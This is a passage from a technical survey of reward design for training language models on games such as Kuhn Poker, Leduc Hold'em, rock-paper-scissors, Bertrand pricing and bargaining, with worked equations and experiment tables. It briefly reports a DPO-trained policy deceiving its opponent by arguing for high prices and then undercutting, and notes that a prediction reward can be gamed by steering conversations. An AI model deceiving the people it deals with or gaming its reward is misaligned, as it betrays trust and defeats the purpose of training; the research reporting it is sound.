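The outcome is quite different if the opponent adapts. If the policy always bluffed, the first player would call with every queen, and bluffing would be worth $-2+b$, which is worse than passing as long as $b$ is below 1. If the policy never bluffed, the first player would fold every queen, and bluffing would pay again. At equilibrium the policy must therefore be indifferent between the two:

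$$-0.5-1.5c+b=-1\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\tfrac13+\tfrac{2b}{3}$$

The bluffing rate follows from the first player's choice with the queen. The second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack at some rate $q$, so the first player faces kings and jacks in the ratio $1:q$. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling loses 2 to the king and wins 2 from the jack. The first player is indifferent if

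$$\frac{-2+2q}{1+q}=-1\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\tfrac13$$

The bonus does not appear in this equation because the first player never receives it. With $b=0.3$, the opponent's calling rate rises from 33% to 53%, but the policy, whose behaviour the bonus was meant to change, bluffs exactly as often as it did without the bonus.

The second player breaks even in chips because the bluffs now lose more, but the first player also calls more often when the second player holds the king. However, the first player's strategy is now weaker. A second player who stops bluffing and still bets the king gains $b/9$ of a chip per hand over the equilibrium result, or 1/30 of a chip for $b=0.3$. In self-play, the bonus for one seat would thus make the model exploitable in the other. Training may circle around this equilibrium without settling there, but the bonus still pushes both players in the same direction.

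### What MARSHAL adds to the result

Few frameworks use the game result alone. Yuan and colleagues make it the main signal in MARSHAL but rescale it and add rewards for the format and length of each response.

They double the tic-tac-toe result to ±2. The best and worst results then differ by 4 in each of their three games, since a Kuhn Poker hand wins or loses at most 2 chips and Mini Hanabi scores run from 0 to 4. Rescaling one game's results does not change which strategy is best, but it changes how much that game counts when a model learns several at once. Even with equal ranges, a decisive game of tic-tac-toe has about twice the weight of a typical poker hand, because at the Kuhn Poker equilibrium described above only 7 hands in 54 are played for 2 chips and the rest for 1.

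The format penalty of −10 does not distort the choice between legal moves, since an invalid move would lose anyway. But it makes long reasoning risky, because a response that runs out of space before giving a move also loses. If extra thinking raises that risk by one percentage point, it must gain at least a tenth of a chip to be worthwhile.

Early in training, the penalty can also outweigh the game's own rewards. Suppose one Kuhn Poker record in ten ends in an invalid response and the others average zero. The mean for that seat is then about −1, so an ordinary loss of one chip gets an advantage of about zero. The policy mostly learns the format until such errors become rare. The +0.05 for a valid response is tiny, but the policy collects it on every turn, so the bonus slightly favours longer games.

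The length term could do the most damage. Yuan and colleagues call it a penalty, but the formula they print pays a bonus for brevity:

$$r_{\text{length}}(l)=0.5\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{l-11}{2048-11}\right)$$

A response of $l=11$ tokens, the shortest that fits the format, receives a reward of 0.5, and one of 2,048 tokens or more receives nothing. The policy also receives this reward on every turn. A first player in tic-tac-toe who answers without reasoning and draws after five turns would receive 2.75 in total, counting the format reward, while one who reasons for 1,700 tokens a turn and wins in three turns would receive 2.41.

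In practice, the policy kept reasoning. Its responses in the tic-tac-toe experiment still averaged 1,700 tokens, a length at which each turn brings only about 0.14 in extra rewards. The KL penalty and the short training run of 200 updates probably helped preserve the reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues also trained tic-tac-toe players with the length weight set to zero and with it doubled. Game scores again use their 0 to 100 scale.

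| Length weight | Tic-tac-toe | Mini Hanabi | Leduc Hold'em | Connect Four | Average tokens | Mini Hanabi games lost to overlong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 23.4 | 1,954 | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 53.7 | 50.5 | 43.0 | 22.8 | 1,700 | 9.6% |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 47.5 | 50.5 | 18.3 | 1,657 | 7.7% |

The length term made no clear difference in the game the players trained on, but it helped in some of the games they had not practised. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop in Mini Hanabi without the term to overlong responses, which forfeit all points in that game. Overlong responses explain less than half of the drop. Excluding forfeited games, the scores are about 48 without the term and 56 with it. If the player trained without the term had overrun only as often as the other, it would have scored about 43, still seven points lower. The remaining gap may come from better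 reasoning or from chance, as the table does not show how much scores would vary across repeated runs.

### GameTalk: rewarding prediction and influence

*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) tested rewards for strategic skills rather than for the format or length of a response. It trained a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters to talk with an opponent, a fixed copy of the same model, before or while playing. On each turn, the trained model reasoned in private and then sent a message or made a move. Each player had at most five turns.

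They define three signals, each for a separate skill. Let $p$ be the probabilities with which the opponent will choose its moves, $\hat p$ the policy's prediction of them, and $u$ the policy's payoff.

- Prediction, which they call internal state evaluation, is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$. A perfect prediction scores zero and a worse one scores below zero.
- Acting on the prediction, or state-relative performance, is $(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[u]-U_{\min})/(U_{\max}-U_{\min})$. It compares the payoff the policy's moves would bring if the prediction were right with the worst and best payoffs possible under that prediction.
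- Influence, or leverage opportunity, is $\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p}[u(a)]$, the payoff of the best reply to what the opponent will really do. It rises if the conversation has made the opponent easier to beat.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 2 points and a draw 1, and the opponent will play paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. The policy predicts paper 50% of the time and rock and scissors 25% each, and it plays scissors. Its reward for prediction is −0.02. Its reward for acting on the prediction is 1, because scissors is the best reply to the moves it predicts. Its reward for influence is 1.4, compared with 1 against an opponent that chooses at random.

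Conchello Vendrell and colleagues prove that the policy's true expected payoff is at most the influence score and at least the payoff expected under the policy's own prediction, minus an amount that shrinks as the prediction improves. In their measurements, the payoff sometimes exceeds the upper limit. One of the models they trained on rock-paper-scissors averaged 1.63 points with an influence score of 1.51. The proof assumes exact probabilities, but the researchers estimated these by asking both models for move probabilities without the private reasoning that normally comes before a move. The resulting signals are therefore rough, which matters if they are used as rewards.

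#### With and without shaping

The comparison of rewards used a restricted version of rock-paper-scissors in which the policy may not play paper and the opponent doesn't know this. All runs used GRPO. One run used only the game result as its reward, and the others added one or more of the extra rewards.

| Reward | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average points | Prediction | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
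| None (untrained) | 17.3% | 33.6% | 49.1% | 0.61 | −0.77 | 1.18 |
| Game result only | 41.7% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 1.10 | −0.81 | 1.15 |
| With prediction | 21.2% | 35.3% | 43.5% | 0.76 | −0.71 | 1.22 |
| With influence | 56.1% | 28.1% | 15.8% | 1.40 | −0.85 | 1.50 |
| With influence and naturalness | 56.9% | 26.1% | 17.1% | 1.39 | −0.95 | 1.55 |

Rewarding the policy for prediction improved its predictions but removed most of the gain in play. A policy can earn this reward without using its predictions, for instance by steering the conversation towards moves that are easy to predict but hard to beat. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues had planned to add the second signal as a further reward, so that the policy would also act on its predictions. They dropped the plan after seeing this result, so the combination remains untested.

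Rewarding influence worked much better, but it changed the goal more than the term "shaping" suggests. The influence score had a weight of 10, so raising it from 1.15 to 1.50 added 3.5 points of reward, more than the 2-point difference between losing and winning. The policy was mainly learning to make its opponent beatable. This happened to help it win, because it also took most of the opportunities it created.

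The policy trained on influence wrote curt, unnatural messages. Adding a reward of 0.1 for replies that a language model judged natural made the conversations more fluent, and the win rate stayed about as high, but predictions became even worse. In one published conversation, the policy hints at rock, its opponent insists on paper, and the policy wins with scissors. In its private reasoning during that game, the policy incorrectly states that rock ties with paper.

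The gain from shaping also depends on the run chosen for comparison. In a preliminary experiment without extra rewards, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues lowered the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.001. The resulting policy played scissors every time and won 57.9% of its games, as many as the shaped policies. The opponent must therefore have played paper in 57.9% of games, which a policy could exploit while ignoring the conversation. This policy lost 27.5% of its games, more than the shaped policies did, and averaged 1.30 points. Weakening the KL penalty thus achieved about two thirds of the 0.30-point advantage that the influence reward had over the game result alone.

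Other settings mattered as much as the choice of reward. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Cutting this set to a quarter of its size reduced the unshaped policy's win rate from 41.7% to 14.2%. Because the results were this sensitive to settings and came from single runs, the ranking of the rewards is more credible than the size of the gaps between them.

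#### GRPO, DPO and STaR

The main experiments added the influence and naturalness rewards to every run and compared three training algorithms. For GRPO, the trainer stops a conversation at one of the policy's turns, makes eight copies, and lets the policy write a different response in each. All eight games continue to the end, and their results determine the advantages of the eight responses. Since the games share the same history up to that point, the trainer doesn't compare hands with different cards.

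Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same branches but compares them in pairs. If response $y_w$ led to a better result than $y_l$ after the same conversation $x$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. In the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) method, the policy plays whole games and learns to imitate every turn it took in those with the highest rewards, so it never learns directly from bad games.

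The first of the three games is ordinary rock-paper-scissors. In the second, Bertrand competition, two sellers set prices in each of five rounds, and the seller with the lower price makes all the sales in that round. Normalised earnings of 0.5 correspond to perfect cooperation at the most profitable shared price, and 1 to taking the whole monopoly profit. In the third, a buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a unit price. The policy plays the buyer, and a bargaining power of 0.5 means an even split of the gains.

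| Algorithm | Rock-paper-scissors wins | Bertrand: normalised earnings | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.3% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73.4% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 70.8% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51.1% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

DPO did best in the two richer games, and GRPO narrowly did best in the simplest. STaR barely improved on the untrained model in Bertrand competition and fell below it in bargaining power. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suggest that STaR settles too early on the first pattern that works because it sees only good examples. They think DPO gains from comparing responses directly, whereas GRPO first reduces each response to a single score. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them.

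In Bertrand competition, the DPO policy learned to deceive its opponent by arguing for high prices and then undercutting it. In one printed example, the opponent charged between $135 and $150 and the policy between $110 and $124, so the policy made every sale. Its prices were still far from the best reply, since charging one dollar less than the opponent would have earned more in each round.

The fixed opponent made such strategies look stronger than they are. It kept playing as if it could trust a rival that had just undercut it, and in the bargaining example it finally sold 15 pairs of boots for $8.33 a pair, though they had cost it $40 a pair. An opponent that also learned would presumably stop making these mistakes, just as the first player in Kuhn Poker adjusts to a bluffing bonus. Every trained policy in these games received the extra rewards, so the results don't show how much shaping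 contributed outside the restricted rock-paper-scissors.

### Does the benefit last in long training?

A potential-based reward leaves the best strategy unchanged, so an unshaped policy could in principle catch up with a shaped one if both trained for long enough. The Generals.io experiments test this over a far longer run than any of the language-model studies above. Straka and colleagues trained eight networks that differed only in their reward and random seed. Four received just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other four also received the change in the potential

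$$\Phi(s)=0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6},-1,1\right)+0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3},-1,1\right)$$

where $a$ and $l$ are the player's army and land, $a'$ and $l'$ are the opponent's, and clip keeps each fraction between −1 and 1. An army 1.6 times as large as the opponent's is worth 0.3, and so is 1.3 times as much land. The potential is zero at the end of the game and $\gamma$ is 1, so a player who builds up a lead and loses it again pays the reward back.

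For the first 1,500 updates, the shaped networks were behind on average. Straka and colleagues do not explain why, but early training placed the two bases only a few steps apart, and at that distance a quick attack probably matters more than land. After 24 hours, or about 5,000 updates, the shaped networks led by an average of 150 Elo points and won 75% of their games against the unshaped ones. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to about 90 points and the win rate to 65%.

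At 48 hours, the average difference came almost entirely from two of the four pairs of networks with the same seed, in which the shaped network still led by 152 and 219 points. In the other two pairs, the unshaped network had caught up, with differences of +2 and −1 points. Four pairs are too few to tell whether the remaining gaps would close.

Straka and colleagues trained the network they finally deployed without shaping, on about ten times as many game turns. It came first in all ten weekly rankings of the public two-player ladder during its deployment and beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier learning program that did use potential-based shaping, losing the other to a connection failure. Shaping is therefore unnecessary for superhuman play in this game, but it is unknown whether it would still have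 helped, because no shaped network trained for as long.

Training runs for language models are much shorter. Yuan and colleagues' specialists learned from about 26,000 records of play, while each network in the shaping experiment learned from about 2.6 billion game turns in 48 hours. A language model will therefore probably stop training long before any advantage from shaping disappears. But it can already follow the rules and often use some strategy when training starts, and a game of Kuhn Poker or tic-tac-toe ends within a few turns, so it has less need for rewards during the game. The Generals.io networks also learned with a value network, which passes a reward back to the moves shortly before it. In a framework without a value network, the same potential could help only by reducing noise.

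## Rewards in poker: chips won or a solver's judgement

A hand of poker is short, so the policy soon gets its reward, but luck decides much of it. Suppose the pot in a game of Texas hold'em holds 10 chips and the opponent bets 5 more. Calling costs 5 chips and can win 15, so it is profitable with any hand that wins more than a quarter of the time. A call with a 30% chance of winning gains 1 chip on average but loses seven times in ten, while one with a 20% chance loses 1 chip on average but still wins one time in five. The right move has the higher average reward, but it takes about 320 calls with a 30% chance of winning to distinguish them from break-even calls, and in a large game the policy rarely sees the same position twice.

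Some researchers therefore take the reward from a solver, a program that computes a strategy close to the Nash equilibrium. A solver can rate a move before the hand ends.

### How many hands it takes

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, up to five public cards appear over four rounds of betting, and bets can be of any size. Players count results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a program play a million two-player hands against itself and found that the results had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand.

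If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the average gain per hand, the gain stands out from zero at the usual 95% level after about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

hands. Strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\sigma=13$, the formula gives 260,000 hands. Even then the test would miss a real edge of this size half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 530,000. In Kuhn Poker, the standard deviation at equilibrium is only 1.18 chips, so the first player's disadvantage of 1/18 of a chip shows up after about 1,700 hands.

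AIVAT removes some of this luck from a match result. After each deal, and after each move by a player whose strategy is known, it estimates how much the random draw changed the expected result and subtracts that change. The corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so they add no bias. In no-limit hold'em they cut the standard deviation by two thirds, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision. The same correction could make chips a less noisy training reward, but none of the language-model studies below tried it.

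A program can learn to play strong poker with chips as the reward if it plays enough hands. Provost and colleagues' program, GTO Wizard AI, learned through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands, thousands of times as many as MARSHAL's specialists played.

### The Kuhn Poker equilibrium

More hands don't solve the second problem of how often to bluff. In Kuhn Poker, the second player has only one equilibrium strategy, in which they bluff with a jack a third of the time and call with a queen a third of the time. The first player has an equilibrium strategy for every number $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/3, in which they bet with the jack with probability $\alpha$, with the king with probability $3\alpha$, and never with the queen. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first player always calls with the king, calls with the queen with probability $\alpha+1/3$, and always folds the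 jack.

With $\alpha=0$, the first player always passes at first, and the six equally likely deals have these average results:

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens | Chips for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | both pass | +1 |
| King | Jack | a bluff one time in three, always called | +4/3 |
| Queen | King | a bet, called one time in three | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | a bluff one time in three, called one time in three | +2/3 |
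| Jack | King | a bet, never called | −1 |
| Jack | Queen | both pass | −1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives the first player's −1/18 of a chip per hand.

As in the bluffing-bonus example, bluffing and passing with the jack are worth the same against this first player. A policy trained with chips won as its reward against a fixed equilibrium player therefore gets no information about the right bluffing rate, however many hands it plays. Provost and colleagues call an error in this rate a frequency mistake. A value mistake is a move that never occurs in equilibrium play and that loses chips even to an opponent who doesn't adapt.

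Only an opponent who adjusts can punish a player for choosing an action too often or too rarely. Self-play provides such an opponent, but the two sides may keep adjusting to each other without settling. *GARIP* (2026), which studies small networks and tables of probabilities, not language models, reports an exploitability in Kuhn Poker of 0.373 for naive self-play and 0.043 for fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past strategies.

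### Randomising after written reasoning

A conventional poker program stores a probability for each move and draws from it. A language model writes its reasoning $z$ first, so its probability of making move $a$ in situation $s$ is a sum over everything it might write:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,z)$$

Once a model's reasoning concludes that it should bluff, it almost always does, so its bluffing rate is mostly determined by the share of its reasoning texts that reach that conclusion. A model can correctly write that it should bluff one time in three and still bluff every time, unless its choice depends on something random in its text. If the user always takes the most probable token, that randomness disappears.

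Untrained models don't mix up their play much. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 made a second raise before the first public cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold to that raise. They observed that models reason about the hand they hold and don't consider the other hands they might have played the same way.

*Poker Arena* (2026) scores mixing as one minus the share of the most common action, and gives 0.35 to 0.55 as typical of equilibrium play. But it groups decisions by betting round and seat, not by cards. In Kuhn Poker, a second player who responds to a pass by always betting with the king and never with another card would score 0.33 without randomising.

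### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most solvers use some form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which finds the right frequencies by adjusting them repeatedly. It works on information sets, which are groups of situations a player can't tell apart, such as holding the jack after the opponent has passed.

1. Both players start with an arbitrary strategy, usually one that gives every legal move the same probability.
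2. For each information set, the program computes the expected result of each move, assuming that both players follow their current strategies afterwards. It weights this by the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves lead there, as if the player had been trying to reach that point. This is the counterfactual part.
3. The regret of a move is its value minus the value of the current mix. The program adds it to a running total for that move.
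4. In the next round, each player chooses moves in proportion to their positive totals, or at random if no total is positive.
5. After many rounds, the program returns the average of all the strategies it used. In two-player zero-sum games, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

This example fixes every choice at the Kuhn Poker equilibrium above except how often the second player bluffs with the jack and how often the first player calls with the queen. Both start at 50%. Bluffing is then worth −1.25 chips and passing −1, so the mix is worth −1.125. The regrets are −0.125 for bluffing and +0.125 for passing, and in the next round the second player never bluffs. In the first round, the second player's bets come from a king twice as often as from a jack, so calling with the queen is worth −2/3 and folding −1, and the first player switches to calling every time. In the second round every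 bet comes from a king, so calling loses 2 chips and folding loses 1, and the total regrets move back towards folding. The strategies keep swinging, but the average frequency of both bluffing and calling approaches one third.

### Regret as a reward

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, turned the solver's running totals into a reward for each move. If $r(a)$ is the total regret of move $a$, the policy receives

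$$R(a)=\frac{r(a)-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the legal moves. The formula resembles GRPO's, but it compares the moves available in one position, not the results of sampled responses. The deal no longer affects whether a move earns a good reward.

However, a policy cannot learn a mixed strategy from this reward. With two legal moves, as at every decision in Kuhn Poker, the formula always gives +1 to one and −1 to the other, even if the solver rated them almost equally. The rewards also stay the same when the policy changes, because they come from a finished solver. In CFR, if a player bluffs too much, the opponent calls more, which lowers the regret for bluffing. With fixed rewards, the policy does best by always choosing the same move at a given decision, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

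Dai and colleagues first trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 5,000 decisions by CFR+, a fast version of CFR, along with reasoning that another language model had written to justify them. They then trained it on the regret reward with PPO, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a response. The model played batches of 64 games against an opponent that moved at random.

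A second model went through the same imitation training and then self-play, with a reward only at the end of the hand. Dai and colleagues describe two versions of this reward. One gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the other gives chips won divided by starting chips. The first is flawed for poker because folding always earns 0, so a policy maximizing this reward should never fold a hand that has any chance of winning.

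In testing, the models played Kuhn Poker and Leduc Hold'em, which has six cards, two of each rank. In Leduc Hold'em, each player gets one private card, and a public card appears between two rounds of betting. The opponents were CFR+, four language models and three programs trained by reinforcement learning. Each pair played 50 deals twice, swapping seats the second time, and the table shows the chips won over these 100 games.

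| Training | Kuhn: against CFR+ | Kuhn: average | Leduc: against CFR+ | Leduc: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −36.0 | −28.8 | −68.5 | −47.9 |
| Regret reward only | −5.0 | +4.1 | −55.0 | −23.6 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | −14.0 | +10.7 | −103.5 | −72.6 |
| Imitation, then regret reward | −2.0 | +17.1 | −34.0 | −9.8 |

In Kuhn Poker, every kind of training helped. The gap between the two models that began with imitation could be due to chance, since luck gives the chip total over 100 hands a standard deviation of about 12, or about 4 when averaged over eight opponents.

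Leduc results are noisier. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.5 chips per game between equilibrium players, or 35 chips over 100 games, though swapping seats cancels some of this. The best model's loss of 34 chips to CFR+ would therefore be weak evidence by itself. But the model also lost to the other three programs, by 37 to 65 chips. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, it lost 70 to 83 chips to each of four programs. Dai and colleagues seem right to conclude that neither reward produced strong play.

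The evidence is weaker on which reward is better. In Leduc, the regret-trained model finished 63 chips ahead of the outcome-trained one on average, a gap too large to be due to chance. However, the two models also trained against different opponents, one against a random player and the other against copies of itself, so the reward may not be the only cause of the gap.

They also argue that regret training fails without imitation, but the loss they cite, 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini in Leduc, is listed in their results table under the outcome-trained model. The model trained on regret alone won 2.5 chips in that match, and its average loss was half that of the untrained model. Imitation seems to help, but it isn't essential. No model in the comparison had only the imitation stage, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning added to imitation.

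### Sound reasoning and bad moves

Dai and colleagues also examined what the models wrote. They found rules of thumb used instead of calculation, factual errors about the cards, and moves that contradicted the reasoning before them. In one example, GPT-4o holds a king and a ten, a hand that wins about 60% of the time. It concludes that calling is the best decision, but then folds.

GPT-4.1-mini graded 20 reasoning texts per model from 0 (worst) to 2 (best) on principled reasoning, factual accuracy and whether the reasoning matched the move. In Leduc, imitation followed by regret training raised the score for principled reasoning from 0.95 to 1.93 and the score for matching the move from 1.68 to 1.86. Factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06, well below the 1.56 of OpenAI's o4-mini. In one example, the trained model recommends calling as the solver's choice when calling isn't legal.

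The outcome-trained model scored nearly as high for principled reasoning, at 1.89, although it lost more chips in Leduc than the untrained model. Imitation had taught it to write expert-sounding reasoning without bringing its play to the same level. A reward for explanations that look good would probably have the same weakness.

### Calling the solver as a tool

Because the model could not do the calculations reliably, Dai and colleagues gave it access to a solver during play. In their system, ToolPoker, the model sends the position to a single interface and receives a recommended move, the chance of winning and the hands the opponent may hold. It then finishes its reasoning and moves. They first trained the model to imitate 5,000 examples of this procedure, then trained it with PPO. The reward was +1 for matching the solver's move and −1 for any other, plus smaller rewards for correct formatting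 and successful tool calls.

ToolPoker lost 3 chips to CFR+ over 100 games of Leduc, and 5 chips in limit hold'em to Deep CFR, a neural-network version of CFR. Dai and colleagues blame occasional errors in using the tool, but luck alone would easily explain losses this small. Removing the reward for matching the solver increased the Leduc loss from 3 chips to 54.5, while removing the format reward or the tool reward changed it by less than 3 chips.

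A player that copies a solver's moves should roughly break even against one, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use a solver dependably, which is a different skill from working out the moves. Copying has one advantage over the regret reward if the solver draws its recommendation at the equilibrium frequencies, because the model's play will then be properly mixed without the model having to randomise.

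*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) achieved large gains without training the models or using a solver during play. An ordinary program identifies the type of position and adds relevant advice, written by expert players, to the prompt. Against GTO Wizard AI, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's losses from 20.4 to 8.0 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5.5's from 13.2 to 5.7. Evidently, the models could use poker knowledge that they didn't apply unprompted.

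### Learning from solver-labelled hands

Consulting the solver beforehand and training the model to reproduce its answers takes less computation. For *PokerBench* (2025), Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues collected positions from six-player no-limit hold'em and labelled each with the solver's preferred move. They kept only positions where the solver gave one move a probability above 50%. After supervised fine-tuning on 110,000 of these positions, Llama-3-8B chose the right move and bet size in 78% of test positions, compared with 54% for GPT-4.

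To see whether this score predicts winning, they took three versions of the model from different stages of training, which had scored 59%, 66% and 78%, and had them play two-player matches of 50,000 hands. The 78% version beat the 66% version by 25 big blinds per 100 hands and the 59% version by 51. The 66% version beat the 59% version by 35. The standard error of such a match is about 6, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

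The best version then lost to GPT-4 by 22 big blinds per 100 hands, despite its much higher score. Zhuang and colleagues attribute much of this loss to an unorthodox bet that GPT-4 often made. Solvers seldom use it, so the training positions hardly covered it. This explanation is plausible, but the loss may also be due to chance, because the match lasted only 1,000 hands and the standard error for that length is about 41 big blinds per 100 hands.

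Maugin and Cazenave (2025) added a second stage of training in *SpinGPT*, a model for a fast three-player tournament in which each player starts with 25 big blinds. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first imitated 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional player. It then trained on 270,000 solver-generated hands, mixed with 50,000 of the human ones, to make the solver's move more likely relative to worse ones. Maugin and Cazenave call this stage reinforcement learning, but the model plays no hands in it, so it is closer to DPO with preferences taken from the solver.

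The final model matched the solver in 78% of decisions, allowing small differences in bet size. Over 10,000 hands, it beat the imitation-only version by 13.2 ± 7.2 big blinds per 100 hands, which is good evidence that the solver data helped. The imitation-only version was the only one to play an outside program, Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion. It won by 13.4 ± 12.9 big blinds per 100 hands, but only after a manual correction. The correction was needed because Slumbot plays with stacks of 200 big blinds, and the model kept betting its whole stack, which is often right with 25 big blinds. Its agreement with an expert on familiar positions had not carried over to deeper stacks.

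### Matching a solver and being hard to exploit

In Kuhn Poker, a player can match the solver's most frequent move every time and still be far from equilibrium play. A player who acts second and follows this rule never bluffs and folds every queen to a bet. This is the cautious player from the first section, with an exploitability of 2/9 of a chip per hand. It would score 100% on a test like PokerBench, and it would also do as well as possible against an equilibrium opponent, because its only mistakes are in how often it makes each move.

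Maugin and Cazenave labelled the move with the highest expected value as correct. But when an equilibrium strategy mixes several moves, those moves all have the same expected value, so the label depends on the solver's rounding errors.

In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) use a better test, which compares the probabilities a model states for all moves with the solver's. They condensed solver strategies into short written rules and added these to the prompts of eight model configurations, without training the models. The average distance from the solver's probabilities fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and agreement on the most likely move rose from 57% to 76%. But a model can state the right probabilities and still not play at those rates.

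None of these studies of solver labels or solver rewards reports exploitability. Matches against GTO Wizard AI don't measure it either. Provost and colleagues point out that the program doesn't adapt, so it punishes only value mistakes. But an equilibrium player breaks even when the seats alternate, so GPT-5.3, which lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, must be exploitable for at least about that much.

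Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026) report exploitability for language models in *Implicit Strategic Optimization*. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to play six-player no-limit hold'em, first by imitation and then by GRPO, with a learned estimate of each move's long-run value as the reward. They put its exploitability at 0.0052 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.0084 after imitation alone and 0.0125 for GPT-4o. These figures can't be exploitability in the usual sense, which is the amount the best possible opponents could win from a player, because the same table shows GPT-4o losing 0.082 big blinds per hand to ordinary opponents, over six times its listed exploitability.

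Exploitability is easy to compute exactly in small games. Leduc has 936 information sets, and *StratFormer* (2026) solved it with CFR to an exploitability below one millionth. Kuhn Poker has only twelve. Sampling 100 responses from a language model at each of the twelve would estimate its move frequencies to within about five percentage points, and a short program could then find the best reply to that strategy. With these 1,200 responses per model, researchers could check whether a reward based on chips, regret or matching the solver makes a policy harder to exploit.

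Training can also aim to win more from weak opponents rather than to minimise exploitability. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained small networks with only chips as the reward and let them see earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc, its network won about 1.0 big blind per hand against weak opponents, twice as much as one trained only against past versions of itself, and remained competitive against equilibrium players. A solver's judgement could not have taught the network to exploit weak players this way, because the best move against them depends on their mistakes.

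## Rewards in bargaining and resource trading: own gain, joint gain or beating the other side

Maximizing one's own gain and beating the opponent are the same goal in a zero-sum game such as poker, but not in trade, where both players can gain. The trainer must therefore decide whether to reward the policy for its own gain, for the players' combined gain, or for its lead over the other player.

### Two trading games

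*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines two games that recur in this research. In the buyer-seller game, the buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost. If they agree on a price, the buyer earns the budget minus the price, and the seller earns the price minus the cost. Without a deal, both earn nothing. In the resource exchange game, each player holds some amount of several resources and has a private value for each. A player's reward is the change in the total value of what it holds.

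Suppose player A holds 10 units of X and values each X at 1 and each Y at 3. Player B holds 10 units of Y and values each X at 3 and each Y at 1. If A gives $x$ units of X and receives $y$ units of Y, their gains are

$$g_A=3y-x,\qquad g_B=3x-y$$

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 X for 5 Y | +13 | +1 | +14 | +12 |
| 5 X for 5 Y | +10 | +10 | +20 | 0 |
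| 4 X for 10 Y | +26 | +2 | +28 | +24 |
| 10 X for 10 Y | +20 | +20 | +40 | 0 |

A reward for A's own gain favours 4 X for 10 Y, the best trade for A that still leaves B with a profit. If A gives x X for y Y, the joint gain is $2(x+y)$, so a reward for joint gain favours swapping everything. A's lead over B is $4(y-x)$, so a reward for that lead favours 2 X for 5 Y over the full swap, even though A would gain 7 more points from the full swap.

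If each player's reward is its own gain minus the other's, the two rewards always add up to zero. Any trade that benefits one player more gives the other a negative reward, so that player would do better to refuse. The only trades both can accept benefit them equally and earn each a reward of zero, the same as not trading. A pure difference reward therefore removes any reason to trade, and even a small penalty for long conversations makes refusing at once the better choice.

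A receives $g_A+\lambda g_B$ and B receives $g_B+\lambda g_A$, where $\lambda$ is 0 for own gain, 1 for joint gain and −1 for the lead. Swapping one X for one Y adds $2(1+\lambda)$ to each player's reward, so both benefit from trade whenever $\lambda$ is above −1. Giving B one more X lowers A's gain by 1 and raises B's by 3, which changes A's reward by $3\lambda-1$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds one third, each player does best by handing over everything they hold, and the resulting full swap gives both their highest reward.

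In the buyer-seller game, the joint gain is the budget minus the cost, whatever the price. A reward for joint gain therefore trains a policy to close every profitable deal but gives it no reason to prefer one price to another. If each side is instead rewarded for how much more it gains than the other, the only price both can accept is halfway between cost and budget.

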